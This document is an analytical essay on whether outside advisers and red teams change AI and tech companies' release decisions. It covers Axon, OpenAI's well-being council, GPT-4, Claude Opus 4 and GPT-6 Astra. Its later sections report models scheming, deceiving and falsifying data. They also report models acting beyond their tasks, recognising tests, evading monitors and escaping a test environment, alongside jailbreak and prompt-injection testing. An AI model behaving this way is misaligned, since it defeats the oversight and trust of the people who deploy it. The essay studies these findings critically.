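Axon makes Taser stun guns and body cameras for police forces. It set up an AI ethics board in 2018, with experts on technology, policing and civil liberties. In June 2019 the board published a report advising Axon not to put face recognition on its body cameras, because the technology was not yet reliable enough and made more mistakes with some groups than others. Axon agreed not to sell it for the time being.

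In spring 2022 Axon's ethics board voted 8–4 against a small trial in which police would use a drone armed with a Taser. A few weeks later, on 2 June, the company's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that Axon would develop such drones to stop school shootings. Nine days earlier, a gunman had killed nineteen children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Nine members, most of the board, resigned. They wrote that they had pleaded with Axon to pull back before the announcement. Axon paused the project on 5 June, the day before they announced their resignations.

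| Test | Face recognition, 2019 | Taser drones, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before Axon had a product to sell | In time for the police trial, but not for the school plan |
| Scope | The board could advise against the whole product | The same, but Axon announced a much broader plan than the one the board had voted on |
| Information | The board had time to study the technology | It had studied the police trial, but had little chance to examine the school plan |
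| Independence | Axon had set up the board | The same |
| Publication | A full public report | Members disclosed their opposition after Axon had announced the plan |
| Response | Axon accepted the advice | Axon went ahead, then paused within days |

The board had the same formal power in both years, but its advice was easier for Axon to follow in 2019. That year Axon gave up a product it wasn't selling yet, at a time when face recognition was getting a lot of bad publicity, and it looked responsible for doing so. In 2022 the board opposed an idea that the chief executive championed. A company that follows its board only when doing so is easy can still have a good record of following advice, which is one reason to look at the hardest case as well as the average.

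Axon has since returned to face recognition. In December 2025 the Associated Press (AP) reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, had begun testing Axon body cameras that compared faces with a watch list of roughly 7,000 people. Smith called this early field research, not a product launch. Barry Friedman, a law professor who had chaired the ethics board before resigning, told the AP that Axon was moving ahead without enough public debate, testing or expert vetting.

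Axon hadn't promised to avoid face recognition forever. The 2019 advice rested largely on the technology's poor accuracy, which has since improved, so a new board might have approved the test. But most of the people who set the conditions had left by the time someone had to judge whether Axon had met them. A company that accepts conditional advice should say who will decide whether the conditions have been met.

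### OpenAI's council and the plan for erotica

OpenAI announced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on 14 October 2025. Its eight members included psychologists, a psychiatrist and researchers on how people use technology. In the announcement, OpenAI said that the council would give advice, ask questions and help define "healthy interactions with AI", and that the company remained responsible for its decisions. *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included* reported that the council had no suicide prevention expert and had met once, to be introduced to the teams working on ChatGPT and the video app Sora.

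Hours after the announcement, Sam Altman posted on X that ChatGPT would offer "erotica for verified adults" in December (404 Media, *ChatGPT’s Hail Mary*). He had not warned his staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. When people criticised the plan, he replied that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). Altman had therefore publicly committed OpenAI to a December launch before the council had held a working meeting.

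Most of what the public knows about the council's advice comes from two *Wall Street Journal* articles that relied on unnamed sources. The first, from February 2026, also ran in Mint as *OpenAI executive who opposed ‘adult mode’ fired for sexual discrimination*. The second, from March, also ran in Hindustan Times as *OpenAI’s Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*. The table separates what OpenAI has said publicly from what is based on the unnamed sources.

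| When | What happened | Who said so |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Altman promised erotica for adults in December | Altman, in public |
| By January 2026 | Council members voiced strong reservations, and OpenAI told them it was going ahead | Unnamed people |
| January 2026 | At a meeting to update the council, members were unanimous in opposing the plan | Unnamed people |
| Early March 2026 | OpenAI postponed the launch, which it had already moved to the first quarter | OpenAI |
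| Late March 2026 | OpenAI put the feature on hold with no date | OpenAI |

According to the unnamed sources, the members' two main objections in January were that users could become emotionally dependent on a chatbot that talked to them about sex, and that minors would find ways in. One member, thinking of users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, reportedly said that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The Decoder wrote that the council "voted unanimously" against the plan, but the *Journal* described unanimous opposition, not a formal vote. Even if all the members objected, some might want the company to drop the feature, and others might accept it once the age checks work.

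The feature has not launched. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a September column in a Brazilian newspaper, reported that the feature had no release date and that ChatGPT's usual limits on erotic content still applied.

The consultation looks weak on the six tests, though it had some substance. It came before the launch but after Altman's promise. The members could object to the whole feature, and did, but OpenAI could overrule them. It isn't known whether they saw the age-checking system's error rates before giving their view. OpenAI chose the members, and it doesn't seem to have published their advice or any reply to it. The company first continued with the feature despite their objections, and later stopped for reasons it did not attribute to them.

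The council refused its approval, so this was not ratification. It could have come close to ratification if the feature had launched in December and the company had mentioned, truthfully, that it regularly consulted eight experts on well-being.

### Why the launch did not happen

OpenAI's first public explanation for the delay did not mention the council. A spokesperson said in early March that the company wanted to "focus on work that is a higher priority for more users" and that "getting the experience right will take more time" (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI delays 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT*). The *Journal*'s unnamed sources said that internal concerns and technical problems had also contributed.

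One technical problem was telling children from adults. OpenAI estimates users' ages from how they behave in ChatGPT. According to the unnamed sources, the system at one point classed about 12% of minors as adults. With about 100 million users under 18 each week, that would be

0.12 × 100 million = 12 million

minors whom the system would have treated as old enough for erotica, though not all of them would have gone looking for it. OpenAI replied that its system performed about as well as others in the industry and that no such system would ever be foolproof. It could catch more minors by demanding stronger evidence that a user is an adult, but it would then lock out more adults, and Tom's Guide noted that some were already complaining that ChatGPT took them for teenagers.

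Outsiders can't tell how much OpenAI's system for identifying teenage users has improved. When the company launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, it did not publish the share of teenagers that the system identifies. A researcher from the RAND Corporation, a policy institute, pointed this out in the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is safer for teens* (2026).

OpenAI had also trained its models to avoid sexual content, and found it hard to make them produce only the permitted kind. When engineers used training data that included sexual material, the models also wrote scenes of incest and bestiality, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which drew on a *Financial Times* report.

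These problems explain the delays well, but not the indefinite hold. Malay Mail's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot amid rising safety and reputational concerns* (2026) reported that in late March OpenAI said it wanted to do long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachments before making any decision. If OpenAI had only needed a better age check, it would have had no reason to study how adults become attached to chatbots.

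That reason closely matches the council's first objection, which is the best evidence that the advice had some effect. However, OpenAI's own researchers had raised the same worry, so the company could have heard it without a council. Wanting to do more research is also a more attractive reason to announce than investors' concerns.

Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation on a product with "relatively small upside", two people familiar with the matter told the *Financial Times*, according to The Next Web. At least eight lawsuits already alleged that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. OpenAI closed Sora the same week it shelved the chatbot, and Business Today's *OpenAI shelves erotic chatbot plans indefinitely amid safety fears, investor pushback* connected both decisions with a retreat from side projects before a possible stock market listing. If OpenAI was cutting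 side projects, it would have had a reason to drop the chatbot regardless of what its advisers thought.

The timing also suggests that the council does not deserve most of the credit. OpenAI had heard its objections by January and told the council the launch would go ahead. In mid-March the company still hoped to launch in about a month, according to Futurism, citing the *Journal*. By the end of March it had stopped the launch, even though the council's opinion had not changed in those two weeks.

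But many more people knew that opinion by then. The *Journal*'s second article made the phrase "sexy suicide coach" famous shortly before OpenAI put the feature on hold. The council may have had more influence through the press than in the meeting, by making the launch more embarrassing and giving worried investors and employees something to cite, though there is no direct evidence for this. Based on public information, the most likely explanation is that technical trouble delayed the launch until the commercial case against it had become strong, and that the council's objections added to that case but did not decide the outcome.

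Knowing more would require OpenAI's internal record of the decision, especially what executives thought of the plan just before and just after the January meeting. If the record showed that they ordered new research on emotional dependence the week after the meeting, this assessment would change considerably.

### What OpenAI has said about the council since

OpenAI has continued to mention the council when it launches products. In May 2026 it introduced Trusted Contact, which lets an adult name someone OpenAI may alert if the user seems at serious risk of self-harm. The council was among the groups that contributed, according to FutureFive's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Trusted Contact for adults* (2026). In October Mathilde Cerioli, a council member, spoke at an OpenAI event on teenagers and AI (Langreo, *At OpenAI Forum, Discussion Focuses on Stronger Teen Safety Measures*, 2026).

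Neither of these is wrong. An adviser who loses one argument may reasonably stay and help with a feature she thinks will save lives. But someone who read only OpenAI's announcements would know that the council had helped with parental controls and Trusted Contact, but not that it had opposed erotica. This is selective publication, as in the earlier illustration with several panels, but spread over time.

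A later version of the council's web page lists six members instead of eight. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* named Sara Johansen of Stanford and Andrew Przybylski of Oxford among the original members, but they no longer appear on the page. OpenAI gives no reason there. They may have left over the erotica plan or for another reason, such as being busy, but the public can't tell.

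### A panel with power to decide

In October 2025, the same month it announced its council, OpenAI gave a different group of experts real power in an agreement with Microsoft, a major investor. Some of Microsoft's rights, including its share of OpenAI's revenue, depended on whether OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI could declare that it had reached AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim before those rights changed.

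OpenAI and Microsoft needed a neutral judge of whether OpenAI had reached AGI, because a yes would let OpenAI keep more of its money and cost Microsoft some. Neither would have trusted the other to decide, and Microsoft was important enough to insist on an alternative. Teenagers who use ChatGPT and their parents have no comparable contract with OpenAI and can't demand a panel before it launches a feature.

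The panel seems to have lost its purpose within months. In April 2026 the companies announced new terms under which OpenAI's payments to Microsoft run until 2030, regardless of OpenAI's technological progress, and Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models runs until 2032. They don't appear to have announced the panel's abolition, but it has little left to settle now that the payments don't depend on AGI. The panel's power came from a contract that the two companies could change without asking anyone else.

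Even at full strength, the panel would only have judged what a system could do, and OpenAI could have released or withheld the system whatever the panel decided. Meta's Oversight Board, which has power over individual posts, is still the closest example of a binding board set up for the public's benefit. Meta created it without a business partner demanding one, which shows that a company can bind itself voluntarily, but Meta did so for a kind of decision where being overruled does it little harm.

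### Resignations and leaks

Members of an advisory board can't stop a launch, but they can resign. The public learns from a resignation that something is wrong, and the company loses any credibility the member's name gave it. Resigning works best if the member is well known, several people leave together, and they are free to explain why. At Axon, nine members resigned at once and published their reasons, and the company paused the project. The resignations probably contributed to the pause, but the school plan had also caused a public outcry, and the company might have backed down without them.

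A member can also resign only once, and she then loses her influence over later decisions. Suppose she expects to improve two later decisions if she stays. Staying would not affect the launch she objects to, but resigning has a 30% chance of stopping it. Resigning then does more good only if the launch matters more than 2 / 0.3, or about seven, times as much as each later decision. These numbers are invented, but the example shows how a sensible person could stay on a council that had just lost an important argument. This reason to stay disappears if the company ignores her so often that she no longer expects to improve any decisions, so a company that wants to keep its critics has to follow their advice sometimes.

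The company can also replace the people who leave with more agreeable ones, or leave their seats empty. Former members of Axon's ethics board could criticise the face recognition test in 2025 only as outsiders. The advisers who resigned over aducanumab's approval did not get it reversed. A threat to resign may be more useful than a resignation, since it gives the company a reason to change course while the member is still on the board, but the public seldom hears about threats that work.

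The other option is leaking, which is how the public found out about OpenAI's council. Leaks are a poor substitute for publishing the advice, because the sources decide what to reveal and readers can't check it. People around the world heard one member's striking phrase, but hardly anybody learned what the other members had said or how OpenAI's staff had answered. The sources may also have been employees with their own objections to the plan.

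People who leak information take a risk. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers whom it accused of sharing confidential material (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*). The researchers said this would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns, and OpenAI defended the dismissals (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). A company whose models can attack computer networks has good reasons to guard some secrets. The researchers were employees, not members of the council. An outside adviser who leaked would lose her seat but not her salary. However, advisers usually know only what employees tell them, so they will know less if employees are frightened.

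A company could make leaks less necessary by agreeing in advance that board members who resign may explain why in public, leaving out details that would help an attacker. This agreement wouldn't harm the company as long as no member had a serious complaint.

### The case for advice without power

The eight specialists in mental health and technology on OpenAI's council had no veto, and they were not obviously the right people to decide what adults may read. Some OpenAI employees argued that banning erotica relied on the same thinking that people had once used to ban gay and transgender subjects, according to the *Journal*'s second article. Psychologists can estimate how many users will become dependent on a chatbot, but they aren't trained to judge how much dependence would justify refusing everybody else. They might also be too cautious, since people would blame them for a suicide but would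 hardly notice if millions of adults missed something they would have enjoyed.

There is also a good argument for keeping responsibility in one place. If a council with a veto cleared a feature that then harmed someone, OpenAI and the council could each blame the other. A company that must make the decision itself, and may have to defend it in court, can't pass the blame so easily. People should want a company to say that it remains responsible, as OpenAI did, even if OpenAI was perhaps also trying to keep control.

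Advisers without power may also hear more, because executives are more likely to share a half-finished idea with people who can improve it but not block it. OpenAI asked individual experts how to word its messages to parents, and the wording changed. This didn't require a vote, and a formal board with binding powers might have spent its meeting debating whether the question fell within its remit.

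These are good reasons for letting the company decide, but not for keeping the advice secret. OpenAI could have published a page in January stating that its council unanimously opposed erotica in ChatGPT, giving the council's reasons, and explaining why the company thought them insufficient. It would still have been free to launch. Parents could have judged the company's explanation for themselves, and the council's silence about other features would have become some evidence that it didn't object to them.

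The company could publish the council's collective view, without names, after the decision. This would largely address an objection executives may raise, that advisers will speak less freely if their words are made public. Some frankness might still be lost, but the loss would probably have been small on a question such as erotica, where the members had already made up their minds and were angry enough that the press heard about it.

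## Published release documents: what red teams and outside testers changed

The public learns more about what red teams find than about what advisory boards advise, because AI companies usually publish a system card with a major new model. In the card, the company reports its tests, the risks it found and the safeguards it added. The company chooses what to include, and by then it has decided to release the model. So when a card mentions outside testing, it helps to know who did the testing, how long they had, which version they tested, what they concluded and whether the company changed anything in response.

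A company can respond to a finding by repairing the fault or by reconsidering the release. Suppose a tester gets a chatbot to write a convincing fake bank letter asking for a customer's password. The company can repair this fault by training the chatbot to refuse, but it still has to decide whether to release a chatbot that may have other faults like it. The tester may have no view on that decision, or nobody may have asked her.

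### GPT-2's release in stages

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any passage of text. OpenAI at first withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce spam and fake news. It released a small version immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November.

Research groups at four American institutions studied GPT-2, and OpenAI published their findings in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* in 2019. Cornell researchers found that readers thought the full model's writing only slightly more credible than that of the next largest version. A group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI released the full model anyway, saying it had so far seen no strong evidence of misuse.

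These groups had months to work before the full release, far longer than some later testers got. The Cornell result was also relevant to whether the full model should be released. If it was hardly more persuasive than a model anyone could already download, holding it back would prevent little harm. But OpenAI had itself made those earlier versions available. A company that releases a model in stages has to show only that each stage is not much riskier than the last, and it can end up releasing a model it would not have released in one step.

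In August, two computer scientists from Brown University, whom OpenAI had not consulted, published their own copy of the full-size model. After that, OpenAI could achieve much less by withholding its own version.

### GPT-4 and a tester who went to the board

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. According to its system card, more than fifty outside experts, in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk, tested the model. OpenAI published some of the early version's dangerous answers beside the launch version's refusals to answer the same questions, so readers could see some of the fixes.

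OpenAI also wrote in the card that taking part in the red-teaming was not an endorsement of its deployment plans or policies, so their participation doesn't show that the fifty experts supported the release. One group, the Alignment Research Center, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources, but it couldn't have endorsed the final version because it had only seen earlier ones.

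OpenAI came closest to asking outsiders about the release itself in a forecasting exercise. The company worried that launching GPT-4 would speed up a race between AI companies, so it asked expert forecasters what would make this less likely. They predicted that waiting another six months and announcing the model more quietly would both help. OpenAI gave the risk of a race as one reason it had spent eight months on safety work before the launch, but it did not report waiting the extra six months in response to the forecast.

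Nathan Labenz, a software entrepreneur and podcast host who was one of the testers, published his own account in November 2023. He had worked on an early version for about two months in autumn 2022. It would do nearly anything he asked, and he found that a version with added protections was easy to get round. He came to think that OpenAI's control over the model was falling behind the model's abilities. When the staff running the programme would not tell him what else the company planned to do about safety, he took his concerns to an OpenAI board member who, by his account, had seen a demonstration but had never used the model. OpenAI then removed Labenz from the programme after hearing that he had discussed the model with people outside it.

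This account is Labenz's alone, and a company has good reason to drop a tester who it thinks has broken confidentiality. Labenz later gave OpenAI more credit, partly because the public version had better protections than the ones he had tested. But his story shows what can happen when a tester hired to find faults forms an opinion about whether the model should be released. The programme gave him no way to raise his concern, so he went to one of the few people who could overrule the executives. He also knew a great deal about the model but almost nothing about the release plan, so he couldn't tell whether his alarm was justified, a problem OpenAI could have fixed by telling its testers more about the plan.

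### AlphaFold 3

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 predicts the shapes of proteins and how they fit together with other molecules, including drugs and DNA. When the company announced the model in May 2024, it said it had consulted more than fifty experts in biosecurity, research and industry about the model's abilities and risks. It offered the model through a free website for non-commercial research, with a daily limit on use, and did not release the code. Readers can infer very little from the number of experts about whether they wanted a closed release, tolerated one, or would have preferred something else.

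Many scientists objected at once because the journal *Nature* had published the research without the code needed to check it, and hundreds of them signed an open letter. Within days, Google DeepMind promised to release the code for academic use within six months, and it did so in November. These scientists changed the terms of the release more visibly than any other outsiders, though they had not been invited to comment.

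The outside experts also pushed the company towards openness. Outside advice about AI depends on who gives it, though people often assume it will be to slow down or restrict access. A biosecurity specialist and a structural biologist might want different things, both for good reasons, and a company that cites "expert consultation" without saying what the experts advised could have heard either view.

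### Six red-teaming exercises and 104 papers

By 2023 companies and governments were presenting red-teaming as an answer to the risks of AI. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) tried to find out what it consisted of. They searched news stories and published reports for recent exercises and analysed six: Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4, DeepMind's on Gopher, Anthropic's on Claude 1 and Claude 2, and a public event at the DEF CON hacking conference that covered several models. They also collected 104 papers by searching academic databases for terms such as "red-teaming" and "jailbreak" (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards) and adding related work they came across.

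The six exercises mostly had broad aims, such as finding "harmful" behaviour. The organisers hoped that testers left to themselves would explore many different risks, but some testers with little time kept returning to whatever was easiest to provoke. Crowdworkers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, whereas two of the companies reported six or seven months of red-teaming before release. Many short sessions can therefore produce a long list of easy faults and miss the difficult ones.

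Disclosure varied just as much. The organisers published specific examples of harmful behaviour in three of the six cases, and they released the full set of 38,961 attacks in only one. Nobody published the complete cost. Some organisers thought the details were too sensitive to publish. That is reasonable for work on national security, but they could still have listed the areas their testers hadn't examined.

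Every exercise found problems, including some that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. No exercise led to a decision not to release the model. The companies made or proposed fixes, but often gave so few details that Feffer and colleagues found it hard to tell whether the fixes addressed the risks.

None of the six exercises stopped a release, but this is weaker evidence than it may seem. Feffer and colleagues don't claim that their cases are representative, and a company that abandoned a model after a bad test would have had little reason to publish a report on it. The hackers at DEF CON mostly tested models that were already in use, and DeepMind never offered Gopher to the public. Only the other four exercises came before a launch they might have prevented. Even if red-teaming stopped a quarter of releases, there would be about a 32% chance that all four would go ahead (0.75⁴ ≈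 0.32).

Feffer and colleagues also offer an explanation, which is more persuasive than the count. A company's own red team will probably never recommend blocking a release, because doing so conflicts with its members' interests. An outside team might recommend it, but usually has no power to enforce it. Feffer and colleagues accept that companies may do good work in private, but they say that offering red-teaming as a cure for every possible risk "verge[s] on security theater."

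### Who decides what counts as a fault

The 104 papers show another limit of red-teaming, which is that a red team has no special authority to decide what a model should be allowed to do, such as write a cruel joke, even if it can show that the model will do it. Feffer and colleagues sorted the papers by the kind of harm the researchers were looking for. In 69 papers, the researchers looked for harm that people disagree about, such as hate speech, which has many definitions. Only 19 dealt solely with harms that nearly everyone rejects, such as leaking private information, and most of the rest covered both.

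Singh and colleagues interviewed practitioners and observed public red-teaming events for *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), a report by the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance. They are interested in who gets to define a failure. If the company writes the policy and asks testers to make the model break it, the testers can report every breach but never get to say that the policy itself is wrong.

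OpenAI describes its practice in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad and colleagues, 2024). The company chooses the testers, decides which version of the model they use, and gives them instructions. It then compares their findings with its policies and turns some of the findings into automated tests that it can repeat on later models. OpenAI also acknowledges limits, for instance that results may stop applying when the model changes.

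This is a sensible way to find faults. Testers of GPT-4o's voice mode, for instance, helped uncover cases in which the model began to imitate the user's voice, a fault that a checklist would probably miss. But the method is designed to identify problems for the company to fix, and the company alone decides how many unsolved problems are acceptable at release.

### Estimating the faults that remain

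A long list of repairs can make a release look safer than it is. If testers find thirty faults and the company fixes them all, the model improves, but finding that many also suggests that others remain. Biologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many fish are in a lake, since they can't catch them all. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and later count how many fish in a second catch are marked.

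Two red teams could do the same with faults. Suppose that one team finds 20 and another, working separately, finds 15. If all faults are equally easy to find, the estimated total is

20 × 15 / (faults that both teams found).

| Faults that both teams found | Estimated total | Found by at least one team | Estimated number still hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 25 | 23 | 2 |
| 5 | 60 | 30 | 30 |

If the teams mostly find the same faults, there probably aren't many others. But if they mostly find different ones, the company could truthfully announce that it had fixed all 30 faults its testers reported while about 30 more remained. These figures are invented.

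Some faults are easier to find than others, and both teams will tend to find the easy ones, so this method usually underestimates how many remain. Jailbreaks may have no fixed total to estimate, since attackers can keep inventing new ones. Still, even a rough estimate of the remaining faults would help people decide whether to permit a release in a way that a list of repairs does not. To produce one, a company would have to have its red teams work separately and publish how much their findings overlapped.

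### Claude Opus 4: advice not to deploy

Anthropic gave an early version of Claude Opus 4 to Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their users. In 2025, Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy this version, either publicly or internally, because it had schemed and deceived so often in testing. Anthropic published the advice in the model's system card that May, when it released a later version.

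Anthropic said it had itself noticed that the early version was too ready to follow harmful instructions, and it believed that more training had largely solved the problem. It judged the released version about as good in this respect as other models on the market. It did not report that Apollo had repeated its assessment on that version.

This consultation does well on most of the six tests of influence. Apollo worked while there was still time to change the model and felt free to say no, the public can read what it said, and Anthropic responded. But nobody can tell whether the advice changed anything, because Anthropic already knew about the problem and would presumably have worked on it anyway.

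Anthropic never released the version that Apollo objected to, so it did not overrule Apollo. It is unknown whether Apollo would have cleared the released version. Anthropic made the repair and judged for itself that it had worked, so people outside the company had to take its word when an independent opinion would have been most useful. Going back to Apollo would have taken time, but it would have produced an outside opinion on the released version, not just an objection to a draft.

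### Repairs that outsiders caused, and repairs they couldn't check

OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent provides much better evidence that outside testers can change a product. The agent, which OpenAI launched in July 2025, can use websites on a person's behalf. Testers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US government, found two security flaws in it. A skilled attacker could have combined these with another kind of attack to take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites they had logged into. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that it had fixed the flaws within one business day.

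OpenAI evidently hadn't known about the flaws, so the testers deserve the credit for the fix. They had seen the agent before its launch, but according to OpenAI they red-teamed it afterwards. Their discovery therefore made the product safer but played no part in the decision to launch it.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its launch in April 2026. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that after six hours of expert work, AISI found a universal jailbreak, one that works on many kinds of forbidden request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, and that its own outside red-teaming had confirmed that the launch version blocked every serious cybersecurity jailbreak it had verified. OpenAI released the model although AISI hadn't been able to test the final version properly.

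Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the article, complained that the public had only OpenAI's word that GPT-5.5 was safe to release, though he added that it might be perfectly safe. OpenAI could also ban users who triggered too many alarms, so one jailbreak would not necessarily have led to disaster. But the people who had broken the safeguards in six hours were well placed to judge whether the repair had worked, and another day or two of testing might have settled the question. Instead, the public learned that a fault had existed and that OpenAI was satisfied with its own repair, which is about what it learned from the card for Claude Opus 4.

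### The outside tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published the results of a good deal of outside testing when it released GPT-6 Astra, its first Critical model, on 3 September 2026. The table, based on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), compares Astra with the company's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Who tested | What they tested | Version and time | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
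| Gray Swan | Whether hidden instructions could hijack the model | A version with safeguards; time not given | With 15 attempts, attacks succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios, against 27.0% for Sol |
| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | A nearly final version; three days | Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, against 36 of 100 for Sol |
| UK AISI | Whether the model kept to its task, and how easily people could monitor it | Version not given; limited time for the monitoring tests | Astra took malicious actions outside its task in 60 of 499 simulations |
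| SecureBio | Knowledge of biology and refusal of dangerous requests | Several versions from before the release; time not given | Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, against 66.2% for Sol |
| Irregular | Ability to attack computer systems | Neither given | Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, against 34 for Sol |
| Four private firms that OpenAI does not name | Ways round the safeguards | Testers could see what was being blocked at each stage; time not given | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria |

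Apollo concluded that the low rate of bad behaviour it found was not substantial evidence either way. It had little time for testing, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. In 41% of Apollo's samples at one setting, and 51% at the highest, Astra's written reasoning showed that it knew or suspected it was in a test. Apollo therefore couldn't have said whether OpenAI should release Astra.

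AISI's work shows why a company shouldn't rely only on tests that it designs itself. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking exercises with tempting targets planted outside the task. Sol attacked these targets in 55% of runs, while Astra never did. But when AISI simulated an exercise in which internet access seemed to be on by accident, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in about 12% of runs. The rate fell to 2 runs in 500 when the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly.

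No real system was at risk in AISI's test, and Astra often considered that it might be in a simulation, so it might behave better when its actions have real consequences. OpenAI published the card and released Astra before AISI had finished further experiments on this question.

The card also includes AISI's finding that the summaries of Astra's reasoning given to outside users were sometimes missing, with up to 80% of them absent in long simulated attacks. AISI noted that this could make monitoring harder if it continued after launch. OpenAI published the finding without saying alongside it whether it had fixed the fault. AISI also ran out of time to test how well the model could evade monitors while carrying out tasks.

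OpenAI justified releasing Astra partly by comparing it with Sol. It wrote that Astra was more likely to respect restrictions, and that this made it confident in the release even though the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. But doing better than Sol is a low standard on a test that Sol failed more than half the time. The comparison also resembles the staged release of GPT-2, since each model only has to compare well with one that the public already has. OpenAI also extended to its customers a monitoring system that can pause a conversation when the model seems to be going beyond its instructions.

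### What outsiders changed about Astra

OpenAI doesn't attribute a particular change in Astra to any of the tests in the table. It does describe a repair made after its own red-teaming found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with attacks on software. The four outside firms found no jailbreaks that met the criteria, which OpenAI wrote. They may have started after the worst faults were fixed, or they may have missed some because they lacked the internal team's access to the model's reasoning and the safeguard policies. It is hard to judge how much their result means without knowing how long they worked.

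OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, which was stricter than the outside evidence required. The outside tester Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, meaning systems with all their usual defences in place. But when OpenAI's own experts set Astra to work on a well-defended browser and operating system, it broke into both. The rating seems to have depended heavily on those internal results. Outside testers may find less than insiders do, and a company that wanted a lenient rating could then cite the outside results.

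According to SecureBio's figures, Astra refused many more dangerous requests than Sol, but it let through 95.3% of harmless requests, compared with Sol's 99%. Testing can't settle whether that trade-off is worthwhile, because it depends on how bad the dangerous requests are and how much the inconvenience to biologists matters.

Outsiders probably had more influence before the testing began, when OpenAI was deciding what would count as a dangerous result. It surveyed 14 outside experts to help set provisional thresholds for three new tests of advanced biological ability. In one test, Astra had to predict how small changes to a protein would affect the protein's function. It scored 0.40, below the threshold of 0.60. Astra also fell short on the other tests of this kind, so OpenAI kept it at the High level for biology rather than moving it to Critical. If the experts had persuaded OpenAI to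 set much lower thresholds, OpenAI might have had to meet a stricter standard before releasing the model. Helping to set thresholds is closer to giving permission for a release than finding jailbreaks is, but the public knows only how many experts OpenAI asked, not what they recommended.

OpenAI's leaders made the final decision through the internal process in the company's framework, judging the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI doesn't report that any outside tester recommended for or against the release.

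Most people who read about the launch will not have read the card, which is very long. OpenAI's much shorter *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, cites "rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing" as a reason to believe that Astra resists misuse. It omits Apollo's warning and AISI's simulated attacks. The overview does include bad news, such as Astra's ability to sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors, but it mentions outside testing only as a point in the model's favour. The outside testers' doubts are in the card. On 9 September OpenAI revised the card to warn more clearly that a model which passed its alignment tests might still fail in other settings, but did not say what had prompted the change.

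### GPT-6.1 Astra: a release that stopped

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the limits of its task and for telling users what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain described a trade-off between laziness, where a model gives up at the first obstacle, and persistence, which may lead it to do things nobody authorised. GPT-6.1 was less lazy than earlier models.

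This was a decision to refuse permission, and OpenAI does not seem to have credited any outside adviser or tester with it. In its November 2026 post *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI said that it holds models back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards, and that a model must pass a safety review before each new stage of its development. It named its own Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board as the reviewing bodies.

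AISI may have had some indirect influence. In its simulations, Astra had done badly at staying within the limits of a task, and less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI held back the next model for a similar fault. But OpenAI already had good reason to take this problem seriously, because over the summer two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

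Employees may also have more influence on these decisions than outsiders, because they see the models first and companies depend on their work. Staff at both OpenAI and Anthropic have warned that some unreleased models are too dangerous to release, according to an Axios report relayed in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic that it might "hold back even when it costs us", but neither mentioned outside advice.

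Outsiders are not known to have stopped a release in any of these cases. Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4 came closest, and it led at most to a better version. Outsiders could have stopped other releases without the public hearing of it, because companies write system cards for models they release. The public first learned about GPT-6.1 from the *Wall Street Journal*. If a tester had privately persuaded a company not to launch a model, the tester would probably have promised to keep quiet, and the company might not want to reveal how bad the model had been.

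Companies could make this much easier to judge by asking each outside tester in writing, before the release decision, whether it would release this version of the model with these safeguards. They could then publish the answer in the system card, even if the tester said that three days was not long enough to tell.

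## Public consultations and citizens' panels run by AI companies

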